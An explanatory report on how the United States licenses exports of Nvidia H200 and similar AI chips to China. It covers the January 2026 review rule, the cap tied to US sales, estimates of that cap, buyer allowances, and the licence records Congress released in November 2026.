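# Volume limits on AI chip exports to China and how continued sales are decided

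## How the United States licenses AI chip sales to China

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but since January 2026 it has allowed some sales under licence. An export licence is government permission to ship a stated quantity of a controlled item to a named recipient. The main chip at issue is the American company Nvidia's H200, which is used to train and run AI models and is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The government now ties the number of chips a seller may export to its American sales, and sets in each licence how many chips a Chinese company may receive. It also requires a licence for chips in an overseas data centre that sells more than a certain amount of computing to Chinese companies.

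Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and US officials had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a notice of November 19. But on November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it would last.

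### BIS, the EAR and ECRA

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences under rules it writes, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR govern exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which allows it to list controlled items, require licences to export them and prohibit unlicensed exports.

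ECRA also lets BIS issue rules without the advance notice and public comment normally required of federal agencies, so a new policy can take effect the day it is published. Outsiders know little about individual licences because BIS must keep licensing information confidential unless release would serve the national interest, as it told commenters in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). There are limited exceptions for congressional committees, which is why the quantities above came out through Congress. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, used powers under ECRA to publish them.

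Since 1995 an executive order has entitled the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to review licence applications submitted to BIS. A department that objects can escalate the dispute through interagency committees and finally to the president. Other parts of the executive branch can also shape the rules themselves. BIS's newest rule covers computing that Chinese companies buy remotely, and the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. (US agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean AI in official documents since a September 2026 executive order.) It is unusual for an agency to announce this about its own rule, and it suggests that documents issued under BIS's name may have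 been largely decided elsewhere in the government.

### Licence requirements and review policies

A licence requirement determines whether an exporter needs permission, while officials use a licence review policy to judge the application. The two are in different paragraphs of the EAR, and BIS can change either without changing the other.

An exporter's chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy that applies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to many countries besides China. It applied a presumption of approval to most of the added destinations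 and a presumption of denial to Macau and Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

In January 2026 BIS changed its policy for reviewing licence applications, but Nvidia still needs a licence to send an H200 to Shanghai, as it did in 2025. Newspaper reports that Washington has "lifted the ban" on a chip usually blur the distinction between the licence requirement and the review policy.

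The licence requirement also covers sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

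### Total processing performance

The EAR uses a measure of computing power called total processing performance, or TPP, to define which chips its rules cover. TPP is roughly a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by bit length largely offsets that advantage.

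The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense data, that is, without the shortcut of skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The South China Morning Post gives the same figure, citing a report by the investment research firm Bernstein. At 8 bits the H200 runs about twice as fast, so speed times bit length comes out the same. The calculation uses the chip's dense speed. Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zeros in a set pattern. Multiplying it by 16 would give 31,664, which would wrongly put the chip above the threshold.

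Under the January 2026 rule, chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 can qualify for case-by-case review when exported to China or Macau. The H200's TPP is about 75 percent of that limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H200's TPP is also almost ten times the threshold at which US export controls begin. A chip between the two thresholds needs a license, but officials can consider the application on its merits.

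TPP does not count memory, which is the main difference between the H200 and its predecessor, the H100. According to the Institute for Progress, the two chips contain the same processing die, but the H200's memory is more advanced and comes in six stacks instead of five, which makes the chip better at inference (running a finished model). Chips with equal TPP can therefore differ in usefulness. BIS partly addresses this by also requiring that a chip exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lists the H200 at 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it meets this requirement too.

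### From the 2022 controls to the January 2026 rule

BIS imposed the first broad controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. It created new entries on its control list for the chips and for computers that contain them, citing their use in weapons design, surveillance and military AI. The controls cut China off from Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip, and the newer H100. The thresholds depended partly on how fast a chip could connect to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for the Chinese market with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS replaced those thresholds with simpler ones that also covered the modified chips.

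Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H200's. The Biden administration did not object to such chips. Its Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China so long as the best ones stayed with the United States and its allies, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, a history of the controls in the technology publication Built In. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

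Policy for the rest of the world also changed during this period. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide by country tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left most of it in the regulations until November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies could not be sure during that year and a half which parts of the rule still applied to them.

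On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of H200s and similar chips to approved customers in China. The decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and, as AsiaOne noted, months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the EAR five weeks later. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the change by saying that controls should evolve with technology and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry.

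The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under the two technical limits, provided they were already on sale in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

To get this treatment, an exporter must report the chip's specifications and the number of units it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity away from chips for American users, and it must rule out military uses and users. It must also obtain from the Chinese buyer a description of the site's physical security, an explanation of how the buyer screens its own customers, and a list of any remote users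 with ties to China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS and the reviewing agencies then approve or refuse the application. Before a shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must confirm, usually from a sample, that the chips match the application. An application without these certifications, or at least a commitment to supply them before export, is reviewed under the presumption of denial.

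The new policy also covers only exports from the United States itself. TSMC, the contract manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment straight from there to China would still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States first, where they are subject to an import tariff. A Chinese cloud company can get case-by-case review for H200s that it will install in Shanghai, but BIS applies the presumption of denial if the company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

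### Where quantity enters the rules

Until 2026, an exporter's chances of getting a licence depended mainly on how powerful the chip was, where it was going and who would use it. The licence stated the number of chips, as any export licence does. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the total computing power that many countries could import, but the Trump administration dropped it before those caps took effect. The limits that now govern sales to Chinese companies are of different kinds and apply at different stages of a sale.

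Under the US-sales cap, an exporter seeking case-by-case review must show that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will stay within 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The number of H200s China may buy therefore depends on US purchases of the chip, which neither BIS nor the Chinese buyer controls.

A buyer allowance is the number of chips that a licence lets one Chinese company receive. Officials set this number when they grant the licence; the January rule doesn't specify one. For months outsiders had only estimates. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the allowances at up to 100,000 chips per company. The records that Congress released in November show a wider range, with 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba,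 according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). In six months, the government approved nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, as CNA reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), but nobody has publicly established how many arrived.

The remote-compute threshold applies to computing that a chip buyer sells to others. A Chinese company, for example, can rent computing from a data centre in another country instead of owning chips. Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers several sites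 if a network joins them into one system. A total of 757 H200s stays below the threshold, at 11,984,824 TPP, and 758 exceed it, at 12,000,656 TPP.

These limits differ in legal effect and scale. An exporter that crosses the remote-compute threshold needs a licence that would not otherwise be required on that ground. An exporter that exceeds the US-sales cap already needed a licence, but now faces a presumption of denial. The buyer allowance is part of the licence itself, so any chips beyond it are unlicensed. If Tencent took its whole allowance in H200s, it would receive about 2.4 billion TPP, nearly 200 times the amount of rented computing that triggers the licence requirement abroad.

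BIS and the reviewing departments can stop a sale by refusing a licence, and Congress can stop one by passing a law. The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that bills to tighten export controls were on a fast track in Congress on December 9, 2026. After Washington approves a sale, Beijing can still block it by withholding permission to import the chips. In November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because they lacked that permission, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

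## The cap tied to sales in the United States

The US-sales cap is in a paragraph on AI chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security added to a supplement to the EAR in January 2026. The supplement lists what exporters must submit with particular kinds of licence application. The exporter must show that the total TPP exported to China or Macau will be no more than half the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total covers the period from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States until the exporter applies.

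### The formula

As a formula, the test is:

E × P ≤ 0.5 × U × P

E is the number of chips exported to China and Macau, U is the number shipped to US customers for US use, and P is the TPP of one chip. P is the same on both sides, so it cancels out, and E can be at most half of U.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers. Their total TPP is about 15.8 billion (1,000,000 × 15,832). The cap is half of that, about 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. If Nvidia has already shipped 450,000 to China, it can ship 50,000 more. After that, it has to sell two H200s in the United States for each additional one it exports to China.

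BIS set no date from which to start counting exports to China. The word "aggregate" suggests that all exports of the chip count toward the cap, and the think tanks that have estimated the cap assume so. If officials tested each application separately, an exporter could win approval for 500,000 chips and then for another 500,000.

Because the American count is cumulative, the ceiling never falls, even as older chips wear out. But it stops rising when Americans stop buying the chip, and they have largely switched to Blackwell. *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses company accounts and press reports to estimate chip sales. It estimates that sales of H100s and H200s outside China peaked at about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to about 127,000 a year later. Even if all 127,000 were H200s and 85 percent went to American customers, they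 would have raised the ceiling by only about 54,000.

### One product or several

BIS's preamble to the rule describes the limit as applying to "aggregate shipments of the product", but the regulation itself counts TPP. These measures give the same result for a single chip but can differ when a company sells several eligible models.

Suppose a chipmaker has shipped 1 million units of a chip with a TPP of 16,000 in the United States, and 400,000 units of a weaker chip with a TPP of 8,000. With the cap applied to each product separately, it may export 500,000 of the stronger chip and 200,000 of the weaker one to China. If it could pool the two, its American total would be 19.2 billion TPP and its Chinese allowance would be 9.6 billion. It could then use the whole allowance on the stronger chip and export 600,000 units.

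For Nvidia the difference would be much larger. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s combined outside China by late October 2025. If 85 percent went to the United States, pooling would allow about 1.8 million H200s to go to China, most of them because of H100 sales.

The regulation appears to rule this out. It identifies the chip by five specifications, including memory capacity and memory bandwidth, and compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities". An H200 has more and faster memory than an H100, so it must be counted separately. If the preamble differs from the regulation, the regulation is binding.

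Neither the preamble nor the regulation supports counting Nvidia's Blackwell sales when setting the ceiling for H200s, but some summaries written for exporters can be read that way because they leave out the word "same". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note to clients, compares the AI commodities an exporter wants to send with "AI commodities shipped to customers in the United States". Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, compares the total TPP of the exports with the total TPP of US shipments. If Blackwell sales counted, the ceiling would be around 4.5 million H200s on Epoch AI's figures.

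BIS did not state whether the old version's US sales would count toward the cap for a slightly revised H200, or whether the count would restart from zero. The exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, which implies that BIS will tolerate some changes.

A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its cap is zero. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* concluded that the cap "effectively rules out" such models. Nvidia's earlier strategy of designing chips for China, such as the H20, therefore can't work under this policy.

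The rule may also cover only chips that were on commercial sale in the United States as of January 13, 2026. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), also a law firm's note, reads the rule this way. BIS included a condition of this kind in its summary of the rule, but the amended regulation contains no date. If the condition applies, makers cannot raise their total allowance by launching a new chip just under the technical limits.

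### What BIS left open

Companies other than Nvidia might also export H200s. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the servers that contain Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. BIS did not specify whether each exporter counts only its own shipments. If each one does, the same chip could count twice, first when Nvidia sells it to a server maker and again when the server maker sells it to an American customer. If BIS counts all sellers of the H200 together, each applicant needs figures from its competitors. A combined count fits the wording better, because the exporter must report the total units shipped to US customers, and BIS did not limit this to units the applicant shipped. Nvidia and AMD would have separate ceilings either way, since their chips have different specifications.

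BIS also did not include a second test after approval. Suppose the ceiling is 500,000 chips and two exporters each apply to send 300,000 H200s before either has shipped any. Each can truthfully show that exports so far are zero and that its own order fits under the ceiling. To catch that the two orders together exceed it, officials would have to count licensed chips that have not yet left the country, but the regulation refers only to chips "exported".

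The rule also does not define "end use in the United States". If an American cloud company buys 100,000 H200s and installs 40,000 of them in Ireland, the natural reading is that only 60,000 count, which adds 30,000 to the Chinese allowance instead of 50,000. But a chip's users may be in a different country from the chip. The rule's supply conditions use the same phrase, and the most detailed study of those conditions is from the Institute for Progress. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) suggests that chips abroad may qualify if they serve American users remotely. Applied to the cap, that reading would allow more sales to China, since American cloud companies run many data centres overseas.

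BIS also left questions about timing unanswered. An exporter may promise the certificate and supply it later, so officials can approve a licence before they have seen the evidence. The exporter must submit the certificate before shipping, but BIS did not explain what happens to an approved licence if the evidence then shows that the order exceeds the cap. It also set no deadline for officials to check a certificate that arrives the day before a shipment.

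### Where the figure of 900,000 comes from

BIS has not published a maximum number of chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calculated the often-repeated figure of almost 900,000 in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), which appeared three days after BIS announced the rule.

Egan and Sanders started from Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025. They assumed that two million of these were H200s, because the H200 reached the market only in the second quarter of 2024. To find the American share, they used Epoch AI's data on supercomputers, which put 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing in the United States and 11.5 percent in other countries outside China. From this they took 85 percent as the US share of sales outside China:

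2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Egan and Sanders then included AMD's MI325X, the other chip they expected officials to license. AMD had sold enough of those to equal 97,000 H200s in computing power. Adding AMD's ceiling to Nvidia's 850,000 brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. They also calculated that the total would rise to 2.3 million if officials licensed every chip under the technical limits, including the H100.

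The estimate changed as others repeated it. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a company blog post, describes the two million as sales to US customers but still takes 85 percent of it. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also attributes to CNAS an estimate of two million sold in the United States. If that figure were right, the cap would be one million.

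Officials reportedly also had one million in mind. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (March 2, 2026), in the version carried by The Edge Singapore, cites unnamed sources who put total shipments at up to a million, based on an upper bound the Trump administration had set earlier. Officials have not explained how they arrived at that figure. IFP's estimate is similar. It assumed that H200s made up roughly half of Epoch AI's 4.3 million and that the American share was 75 percent, and arrived at about 787,500 H200s, plus 29,600 MI325Xs. It allowed for a combined total of up to one million in case the sales data were too low.

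### Testing the ceiling against sales data

All these estimates depend on how many H200s reached American customers, but Nvidia has never published H200 sales separately from H100 sales. Epoch AI has estimated the H200's share of their combined sales over time, largely from reports by the market research firm TrendForce. Multiplying those shares by Epoch AI's sales figures gives a rough count. Epoch AI gives no single share for the period after March 2025, so the table uses a range for it.

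| Period | H100s and H200s sold outside China | H200 share | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 649,000 | 5% | 32,000 |
| July–September 2024 | 791,000 | 25% | 198,000 |
| October–December 2024 | 681,000 | 55% | 375,000 |
| January–March 2025 | 329,000 | 85% | 280,000 |
| April–October 2025 | 378,000 | 85–100% | 321,000–378,000 |
| Total | 2,828,000 | | about 1.2–1.3 million |

If between 75 and 85 percent of these chips went to American customers, the ceiling for H200s is between about 450,000 and 540,000, far below the estimates from CNAS and IFP. For the number of H200s to reach two million, they would have to make up about 92 percent of all the H100s and H200s sold from July 2024 onwards, but TrendForce reported that customers were still mostly taking H100s that summer.

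Unsold chips probably explain much of the gap. Epoch AI also arrives at about two million H200s, but it treats this as the number produced, of which about 1.3 million had shipped and 700,000 were still in stock at the start of 2026. The cap counts only chips shipped to customers. (Epoch AI derived its two million partly from Bloomberg's one million, so the two figures do not confirm each other.)

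The lower ceiling is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, although it is most confident in those for Nvidia. Nvidia disclosed selling four million H100s and H200s outside China through October 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's 4.3 million. The data also stop in late October 2025, and any H200s sold in the United States since then raise the ceiling. But Nvidia could reach 850,000 only if American customers had received 1.7 million H200s, at least 600,000 more than this count suggests, which is unlikely given how far sales had already fallen. IFP reports sales of only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the fourth quarter of 2025, but this exaggerates the drop because Epoch AI's figure covers less than four weeks. At that pace, sales for a full quarter would be about 82,000.

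### The two supply certificates

The same paragraph of the regulation requires the exporter to certify that sales to China won't leave American customers short. The certification covers both finished chips and the factory capacity needed to make more.

For finished chips, the exporter promises not to fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States beyond normal delivery times. The promise covers all of the exporter's "advanced-node integrated circuits", which IFP notes include gaming processors and server chips. IFP reported in March 2026 that Nvidia was expected to cut production of some gaming processors by 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips. An American retailer's unfilled order for gaming cards could therefore be a problem for an H200 licence.

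The exporter certifies that making chips for China will not take up capacity at foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users. This covers global capacity and every American user, so Nvidia's certification depends on the orders that Google, Apple and its other competitors place at TSMC. IFP notes that an applicant cannot know about those orders and proposes that BIS ask TSMC and the memory makers directly. It suggests asking, for example, how fully TSMC's production lines are booked and what else would be made from the same materials if officials refused the export.

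IFP found little public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive American buyers, because US demand for new ones had fallen sharply. But IFP argues that an export does take a chip from the US market if even one American customer would buy an H200 at the Chinese price and cannot get one. Only Nvidia's private order and price records could show whether such a customer exists. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while online prices in the United States ran from $30,000 to $34,000, though some large customers could reportedly get H200s for as little as $17,000.

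Newly made H200s are much harder to justify. Making them requires TSMC production equipment, packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory that newer chips also need, and all of these were in short supply in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for its most advanced production was about three times capacity. The memory maker Micron could meet only 50 to 66 percent of customer demand. In early March, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. IFP takes this as direct evidence that factories making H200s for China would otherwise make chips for American customers.

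IFP also estimated how much computing power American customers would lose if Nvidia made more H200s for China. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind, so making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is more than twice as fast, American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This is a maximum, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all. Industry sources also told IFP that Amkor, an American packaging company, was packaging most of the H200s for China, which would somewhat reduce the demand on TSMC. Even so, IFP's evidence on memory and chip production is strong enough that Nvidia could hardly certify new H200s honestly in 2026. CNAS reached the same conclusion in January, writing that the condition "seems impossible to credibly meet".

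### Which limit binds first

Which limit would stop sales first depends on the actual size of the cap. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s and related Grace Hopper chips in stock at the end of 2025 and expected to make another 1.3 million for Chinese customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If the cap is around 500,000 chips, Nvidia could reach it from stock alone, and the cap is the limit most likely to stop sales. If it is 850,000 or more, Nvidia would run out of stock first, and the foundry certificate would stop sales at about 700,000. The certificate on order delays could in principle block even the first sale, but the public evidence for that is weak.

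Officials do not seem to have applied these limits so strictly. Inquisitr reported that by May 2026 they had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, more than Nvidia had in stock and well above the lower estimate of the ceiling. Unless a large share of these chips were other models, officials either had much higher figures for US sales or did not enforce the conditions when they issued the licences. Approving more chips than the ceiling would not in itself breach the cap, which applies to exports.

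Exports have been much smaller, at least by Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to October 25, which would be about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast includes no more such sales.

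These numbers are hard to reconcile with the Reuters report of around 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in November. Chips exported from the United States to Hong Kong should count towards the cap as exports to China. If the report is right and the chips arrived under licence, Nvidia may already have exceeded the lower estimate of its cap, even though Beijing has not let the chips into the mainland.

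### Arguments over the design

BIS said in the preamble that it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and to protect the factory capacity that American users depend on. The cap serves the first aim as far as imports go, because American customers will have received at least twice as many H200s as Chinese customers, however many Chinese companies order. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million by January 2026, according to IFP, so exports could have been several times larger without a cap.

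A ceiling based on an old chip also matters less over time. CNAS, which opposes the sales, acknowledges that if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will grow. Egan and Sanders argue that this reduces the harm to national security but does not eliminate it.

They are more worried that officials will apply the same formula to Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold Blackwell chips with the computing power of about 6.4 million H200s by late October 2025. With 85 percent of them in the United States, a 50 percent cap would allow China the equivalent of about 2.7 million H200s, more than five times the lower estimate of the current H200 ceiling. That ceiling would keep rising because Americans were still buying Blackwells in large numbers.

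CNAS also objects that the cap is not a firm limit, because officials can set aside the presumption of denial in a particular case and BIS can change the percentage at any time. This is accurate, but it is also true of most export controls that BIS writes without a specific instruction from Congress. The GAIN AI Act, which failed in 2025, would have given American buyers priority by law.

The supply certificates protect only users in the United States. As CNAS points out, Nvidia could delay orders from Japan or Britain to supply China and still comply, even though the administration is also trying to sell American AI systems to its allies.

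## Licences for individual Chinese buyers

Within the US-sales cap, how many chips a Chinese company may receive depends on the licences BIS grants. For example, Nvidia might want to send 50,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai that would use some and rent out the rest.

### From filing to decision

Nvidia files its application through SNAP-R, the Bureau of Industry and Security's online system. The Export Administration Regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, require it to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract. The contract can be conditional on approval, so the Shanghai company risks little by ordering more chips than it expects to get.

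Nvidia must also supply the certifications for case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 100 extra applications a year to add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too low, because the exporter has to collect a foreign company's customer list and details of its security arrangements.

Executive Order 12981, which gave other departments a part in licensing in 1995, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

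If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which has members from all four departments and a chair appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The chair considers their views and decides within 14 days. For most goods, including chips, the committee doesn't vote, so the chair can approve a licence even if State, Defense and Energy all object.

A department that still objects has five days to appeal, and a Senate-confirmed official has to make the appeal. A committee of assistant secretaries then decides by majority vote within 11 days. A department that loses there has another five days to take the case to a cabinet-level board, which also has 11 days to vote, and then five days to appeal to the president. Together these periods make up the 90 days that the order allows:

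9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90

The time limit for reviewing an application pauses while BIS waits for information from the exporter or checks the buyer in China, so a case can take longer. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, testified that applications involving China took about 77 days on average in fiscal year 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications (Shepardson, Reuters).

If BIS approves the application, it issues the licence and sets its conditions. If it intends to deny the application, it must first tell the exporter why and allow 20 days for a response. It can also return the application without action, leaving it undecided, for example because documents are missing or the exporter has withdrawn the request. The exporter can then apply again. Estevez told Congress that the government had approved 69.9 percent of China applications in 2022 and denied or returned the other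 30.1 percent. Because he combined denials and returns, the figure does not show how often officials refused a sale on its merits.

### Conditions on the buyer and its customers

Apart from the limits on quantity, most of the January rule's conditions concern who will use the chips. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The EAR's definition of a "military end user" includes armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies, and any company whose work is intended to support military uses.

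The transaction also cannot involve anyone under certain Treasury sanctions or on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. The Entity List condition is effective only if BIS keeps the list up to date. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

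These barred users may not use the chips remotely either, so Nvidia must submit the Shanghai company's screening procedures and its list of remote users with ties to China or the seven other places. A Chinese cloud company's list could include nearly every customer that will rent the chips, while an American company's might be short. BIS did not say whether the exporter must update the list when new customers sign up.

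Further conditions apply if the buyer rents out computing, as the Shanghai company does. Nvidia must verify that the company will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises the transfer. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware. Nvidia must also verify that the company will not give barred users remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

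On a plain reading, the condition on weights would stop a cloud company from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, has released many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. It would need BIS's permission to release a model trained on these chips, or would have to use other hardware. A carmaker that kept all its H200s for its own use would not face this restriction, because the condition covers only companies that rent out computing.

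The rule requires only a description of the buyer's physical security arrangements. It does not specify guards, cameras or inspections. The officials reviewing the application decide whether the description is good enough, so two buyers with very different precautions could both receive licences.

### Laboratory testing

Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample that it chooses from each shipment. It must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the figures in the application.

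The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and carry out the tests there. No company based in Macau or Country Group D:5 may control it. The laboratory cannot own a stake in the buyer, the exporter or anyone else in the transaction, or earn anything from the export beyond its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter names a replacement.

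These tests can catch an exporter that ships a more powerful chip than it declared, but they can't detect a dishonest buyer because they take place before the chips leave the United States. They also add a step to the chips' detour through the country, where the exporter must pay a 25 percent import duty, as ArentFox Schiff notes.

### The records released in November 2026

Congress got the licence records through ECRA's exception for its committees. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that BIS provides protected information when the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee requests it under the statute. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren made such a request about the H200 on December 22, 2025 (Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, 2025). By July 2026 Commerce had given Congress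 a confidential list of applications and their status. On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the records.

The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which dates BIS's summary to May 11. Each approved application covered about 42,000 chips on average. Of the approved chips, 579,868 were Nvidia H200s and 300,000 were AMD chips, according to an investment blog post, *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026).

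Four buyers attracted most of the attention, because the Pentagon lists them as Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

BIS approved about 26 percent of the 3.4 million chips that exporters asked to sell. The request was several times what any published estimate of the US-sales cap would allow, so officials would have had to turn down most of the chips even if they trusted every buyer. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how carefully they examined each buyer. Inquisitr reported that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, had told CNBC that the rate did not sound like officials were approving everything "willy nilly".

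BIS may not have refused the other 2.5 million chips. Some requests could still have been under review in May, and BIS could have returned others without action. If an exporter refiled a returned request, the total may include the same chips twice. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals.

The Institute for Progress had estimated that the cap would let AMD send China about 29,600 MI325X chips. If all 300,000 of the AMD chips were MI325Xs, officials approved about ten times that number, although the cap applies only to chips that are actually exported.

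The records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11, according to Inquisitr, which cites the Washington Examiner. Many readers mistook the approvals for deliveries. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to military-linked companies. His percentage is right for approvals, since the four listed buyers account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips, but deliveries had not begun. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

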